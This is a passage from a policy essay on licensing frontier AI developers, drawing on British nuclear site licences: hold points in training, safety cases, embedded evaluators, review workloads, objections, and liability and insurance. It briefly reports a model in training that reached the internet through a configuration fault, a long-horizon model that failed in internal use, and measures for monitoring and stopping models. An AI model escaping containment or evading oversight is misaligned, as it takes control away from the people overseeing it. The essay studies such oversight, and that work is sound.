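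The FAA limits such disruption by setting shorter deadlines for more serious dangers. An AI authority could likewise give a developer a week to correct a moderate fault and reserve immediate suspension for the worst ones. It could also require developers to be ready for a partial withdrawal. June's order was aimed at foreign nationals, but it became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic couldn't separate them from other users. The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to throttle them as well as shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A licence could also require the ability to switch off particular tools or block access for particular groups of customers.

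A licence could also require the developer to keep an earlier approved version ready to restore. OpenAI restored an earlier version when it rolled back GPT-4o, and many of Anthropic's customers used Opus 4.8 as a substitute in June. But a substitute removes the danger only if it lacks the dangerous ability, and according to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws Fable found in Amazon's report.

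## Combining the steps in a lifecycle licence

An emergency order applies only after something has gone wrong, and most of the other tools also cover only one moment in a model's life, such as an update or the discovery of a new ability. A lifecycle licence would combine these tools by attaching duties to every stage from training to retirement. Britain has regulated nuclear sites in roughly this way for decades.

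### The British site licence

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issues one licence for the whole life of a nuclear site and attaches the same 36 standard conditions to every licence. According to Lexis+, the standard set dates from 1990, the last condition was added in 1999, and breaking any condition is a crime.

The conditions rarely tell an operator how to do something. A typical one in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) requires the operator to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for a task. The operator writes the procedure, and ONR can choose to approve parts of it. The operator can't alter approved parts without ONR's agreement. The table lists the conditions most relevant to AI.

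| Condition | What the operator must do | Possible equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 14 Safety documentation | Write safety cases for every phase from design to decommissioning | Keep a safety case from before training until retirement |
| 15 Periodic review | Reassess the safety cases systematically | Reassess each model with current test methods |
| 19 Construction or installation of new plant | Divide the work into stages where appropriate | Divide a training run into stages |
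| 21 Commissioning | Test the plant before operating it | Test the model before release |
| 22 Modification or experiment on existing plant | Sort changes by their importance to safety | Sort updates the same way |
| 31 Shutdown of specified operations | Shut down if ONR orders it, and restart only with consent | Suspend a model or a training run |
| 35 Decommissioning | Plan and carry out decommissioning | Delete or secure the weights |
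| 36 Organisational capability | Keep enough money and staff, and control reorganisations | Keep enough safety and security staff |

Under ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), an applicant with a suitable site and a capable organisation can get a licence before it has produced the safety report that justifies construction. ONR then sets hold points, where the operator must stop until ONR gives permission to continue. The operator usually needs this permission before pouring the first concrete that matters to safety, bringing in fuel, and starting the first chain reaction. An AI authority could likewise license a company before its model exists and examine the model at later hold points.

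The NRC wrote the criteria for modifications in 10 CFR 50.59 for every American operator, while each British operator writes its own procedure for sorting modifications and ONR decides which ones need its consent. An AI authority using the British method could begin by requiring consent for many kinds of update, then fewer as it learned more, without waiting for a new regulation. But two developers might sort the same update differently. The method also gives the regulator a lot of discretion, and a company has no statutory right of appeal if ONR refuses it a licence, although it can ask a court to review the decision.

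British operators also have to keep reconsidering old approvals. ONR's *LC 15*, a guide for inspectors, describes short reviews every year or at planned shutdowns, a full review about every ten years, and extra reviews after incidents. In a full review, the operator compares its plant with current standards for new plants. It must make all reasonably practicable improvements and justify any remaining shortfall.

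The United States has no ten-year review of this kind. An American reactor licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for 20 years at a time, but the renewal review focuses on ageing equipment. If the NRC wants an improvement before then, it usually has to show that the benefit justifies the cost, whereas a British operator has to show why an improvement isn't reasonable. The British approach seems better for AI, because a developer couldn't avoid making an improvement just by pointing to the lack of reliable figures on harm.

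The British system may soon change. A government taskforce recommended wide-ranging reforms in November 2025, partly because of the cost and delay of British nuclear projects. ONR's revised principles for judging safety were also due to be published in December 2026, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*.

### From training to retirement

Some AI companies already test their models at several stages. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that company policies typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and afterwards. Under a licence, the developer could not move to the next stage until the authority had accepted the results.

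Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) describes how this could work for training. Before a large run, the developer would give the authority details of the model, a timetable and a forecast of how its abilities would grow, and would show that agreed security measures were in place. The authority would monitor the run and, while it continued, agree with the developer on the requirements for release and on experiments to test each one. Agreeing on the experiments early makes it harder for the developer to pick flattering tests later. But the agreed requirements and experiments could miss an ability nobody had forecast, so the authority would need to be able to add to them until the model was released.

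A long training run could have its own hold points. OpenAI imposed one on itself in August 2026, when it delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Around the start of December, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. A limit based on perplexity alone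 would therefore share a weakness of the compute threshold. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

The next hold point would come before employees start using the model for their work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways earlier tests hadn't caught. The company suspended access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before letting some employees use the model again. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

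Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a further pause before a new model helps build its successors. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he asked Congress, in an essay on 30 November, to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a reactor. Anthropic's own rule requires a wait of only 14 days and exempts safety work.

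For release, *Certified Safe* proposes a deployment card that states the conditions under which the developer may offer the model. The card could name the approved safeguards, system prompt and tools. The developer would sort later updates using a procedure the authority had approved, and could make some of them under a change control plan. It would also have to keep its reports current. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says OpenAI has committed under EU rules to review its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities.

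Some duties would apply at every stage, including protecting the weights, reporting incidents and being able to stop a model quickly. OpenAI says its "Control Room" can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. British operators have to rehearse their emergency arrangements, and an authority could likewise make OpenAI demonstrate the 35-second stop in a drill.

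British site licences have no expiry date, because the periodic reviews serve a similar purpose. Approval for an AI release should probably expire, perhaps after a year, since a fixed date would force someone to test the model again with the latest scaffolds. Customers would need protection if the authority was late in deciding on a renewal. An American reactor operator that applies for renewal at least five years before its licence expires can keep running until the NRC decides, and an AI developer could have the same right if it applied a month or two before expiry.

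*Certified Safe* has no separate stage for retirement, but a withdrawn model can still be stolen. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. In Britain, a nuclear operator normally remains responsible for its site after the licence is cancelled, until ONR confirms that nothing there poses a radiation danger. An AI developer could similarly remain responsible for securing a retired model until it had deleted every copy it controlled or the authority agreed that the model was no longer dangerous.

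### Keeping a safety case current

A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. A developer might claim that its model can't help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack. That claim could rest on test results, on an argument that the testers tried hard enough, and on limits to the tools users can connect. A developer that adds a tool can then see which parts of the argument no longer hold.

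In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues distinguish arguments that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe from arguments that control measures would prevent one or that the model can be trusted not to cause one. The claim about cyberattacks is an argument from inability. Further training could quickly invalidate it, and the developer would then need different evidence to show that its safeguards work.

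Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024) proposed partly automating this upkeep in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*. Their system links claims to measurements, such as a score on a hacking test, and alerts the developer when a measurement no longer supports its claim. They demonstrated it on a template for cyberattacks, so it is unclear how well it would work at a company that changes its models every week. It also can't alert the developer to a danger left out of the safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still describe the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent".

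In September 2026 OpenAI published its thinking on safety cases for frontier training runs. It wants evidence about the model's alignment, the training environment, containment and monitoring, along with written dissents and approval from senior leaders. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that following the whole list would be a big improvement but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases, but it still decides for itself whether each one is good enough.

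A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's recently completed safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was already safe. AI developers could easily make the same assumption about a model that millions of people have used without a disaster. Someone outside the company should therefore be responsible for looking for flaws in the safety case.

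### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Since autumn 2026 Anthropic has had outside evaluators working inside the company, and Amodei wants the law to require them at other developers. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that these evaluators would have "employee-like access". They could read failed tests and internal objections, and watch how staff decide which updates are minor. They could also check a company's account of an incident, such as OpenAI's statement that it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a configuration fault let a model in training reach the internet on 20 September.

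The NRC's resident inspectors do similar work, but they are government employees. The NRC normally moves them after seven years at most, so that they don't become too close to the staff they inspect. An evaluator whom a company invites in may worry about losing access after a critical report. A licence could guarantee evaluators access, let them report directly to the authority, and bar them from taking a job at the company for a year or two afterwards.

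### The cost of reviewing eight releases

Suppose a developer makes eight releases in a year and the authority spends 60 days on each, the longest review the American AI Security Act would allow. One team taking them in turn would need 480 days, so it would fall 115 days further behind every year. If two releases got the full review and six got a five-day check, the total would be:

2 × 60 + 6 × 5 = 150 days

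Each extra full review adds 55 days. The team could manage five in a year, which would take 315 days, but a sixth would bring the total to 370. More teams could work in parallel, but a developer with eight releases a year would still have a new one about every 46 days, before a 60-day review of the last one could finish.

The saving depends on sorting the releases correctly. If the developer wrongly labels one of the two major releases as minor, the total falls to 95 days, but only because a possibly dangerous model has gone out after a five-day check. To discourage mislabelling, the authority could give a full review to one randomly chosen release among the seven labelled minor. The total would return to 150 days, but the authority would have only a one in seven chance of picking the mislabelled release. It would need stiff penalties for careless sorting, or an embedded evaluator who had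 seen how the developer chose the label.

With ten such developers, the authority would need just over four teams if it sorted the releases and more than 13 if it fully reviewed every one.

### Objections to licensing

Governments may not have enough experts for even four teams. The people who can test a frontier model could earn far more by building one. An AI authority could charge the companies it regulates, as ONR does, and use the fees to pay more than normal civil service salaries. Licensed private verifiers, like those in the FRONTIER Act, could do some of the testing. The authority would still need enough experts of its own to recognise bad testing, so it should probably start with a few hold points and add more as it hires.

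Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. As Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports, he also argues that regulation designed for laboratories with large legal teams would let those laboratories write the rules and shut out competitors. Large developers' support for regulation adds to such suspicions. Writing on behalf of OpenAI, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

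Nuclear regulators have had this problem too. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974 largely for that reason. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found Japan's nuclear governance before the Fukushima accident encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge". An AI authority should therefore be separate from any department that promotes the industry. The FRONTIER Act would put its new office in the Commerce Department, which also helps American companies sell abroad. Independence wouldn't fully prevent capture, but leaving safety to the companies would give them even more control over the rules.

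A licence could also be too expensive for small developers. Under Anthropic's June 2026 framework, according to Baker Botts, the rules would apply to a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. That would exempt start-ups, but a company catching up with the leaders would face the full cost as soon as it crossed either threshold. The authority could phase in the duties over a year or two, starting with security and incident reporting.

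Waiting for permission could delay safety fixes, but the British conditions allow for urgent ones. An operator normally has to take certain safety proposals to a formal meeting of its nuclear safety committee, but it can get advice on urgent proposals more quickly under arrangements that ONR has approved in advance. An AI authority could likewise approve a developer's emergency procedure in advance, and check afterwards that the developer had used it only in emergencies.

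Developers might move abroad, or foreign rivals might overtake them. President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A country with a large market can require a licence from anyone who sells there, wherever they trained the model, but it can't easily supervise training in another country. Amodei would protect the American lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and by preventing China from using data centres remotely. He says the lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and half of that lead if Chinese developers didn't wait too, and the wait would recur with each new model.

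The objection about unlicensed open models is harder to answer, because a licence doesn't affect copies people already have or weights published in other countries. OpenAI wants international standards that cover both open and closed models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Until governments agree on such standards, licensing can only delay general access to dangerous abilities, probably by months.

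Other critics think licensing would permit too much. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. Licensing rests on the assumption that a developer could, in principle, produce enough evidence to justify approval. If no evidence could show that people would keep control of a superintelligent system, the authority would have to refuse every application for one, which would amount to a ban.

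### Disclosure, liability and insurance

A government could require developers to disclose what they do instead of making them ask permission. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei argued for this in June 2025, when he wanted a national standard requiring developers to adopt and publish testing policies. Disclosure is cheap and delays nothing, but it doesn't stop a company from reporting a danger and releasing the model anyway. By November 2026, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block models as well.

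Liability lets developers choose their own precautions and makes them pay for harm if those precautions are inadequate. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary safety standards already have some legal force in the United States through negligence law. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found the owners at fault because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court could similarly find that an AI developer should have run a cheap safety test, even if its competitors didn't.

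The threat of a lawsuit weakens when the possible damage exceeds everything a company owns, because it can't lose more than that. The US Price-Anderson Act responds by requiring reactor operators to buy insurance and to contribute after a major accident at any operator's plant, which together provide about $16 billion. As aashishreddy explains, every operator therefore has a financial reason to care about the others' safety, and the insurers send their own engineers to inspect plants. But the worst accidents can cost far more than $16 billion. Japan's government has estimated the cost of Fukushima at more than 23 trillion yen, or roughly $150 billion.

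Liability for AI would also raise disputes about causation. Investigators can trace a radiation release to a reactor, but a biological attack might involve a chatbot's advice, a textbook and a supplier's mistake. Lawmakers could make a developer's responsibility easier to prove by requiring detailed records, or by presuming that the developer was at fault if those records were missing.

American reactor operators must hold a licence and carry insurance. An AI law could require both too. Amodei's proposal would leave companies liable for harm even if they followed all the new safety rules. A licence might make AI easier to insure, because insurers need standard safety tests to tell a careful developer from a careless one.
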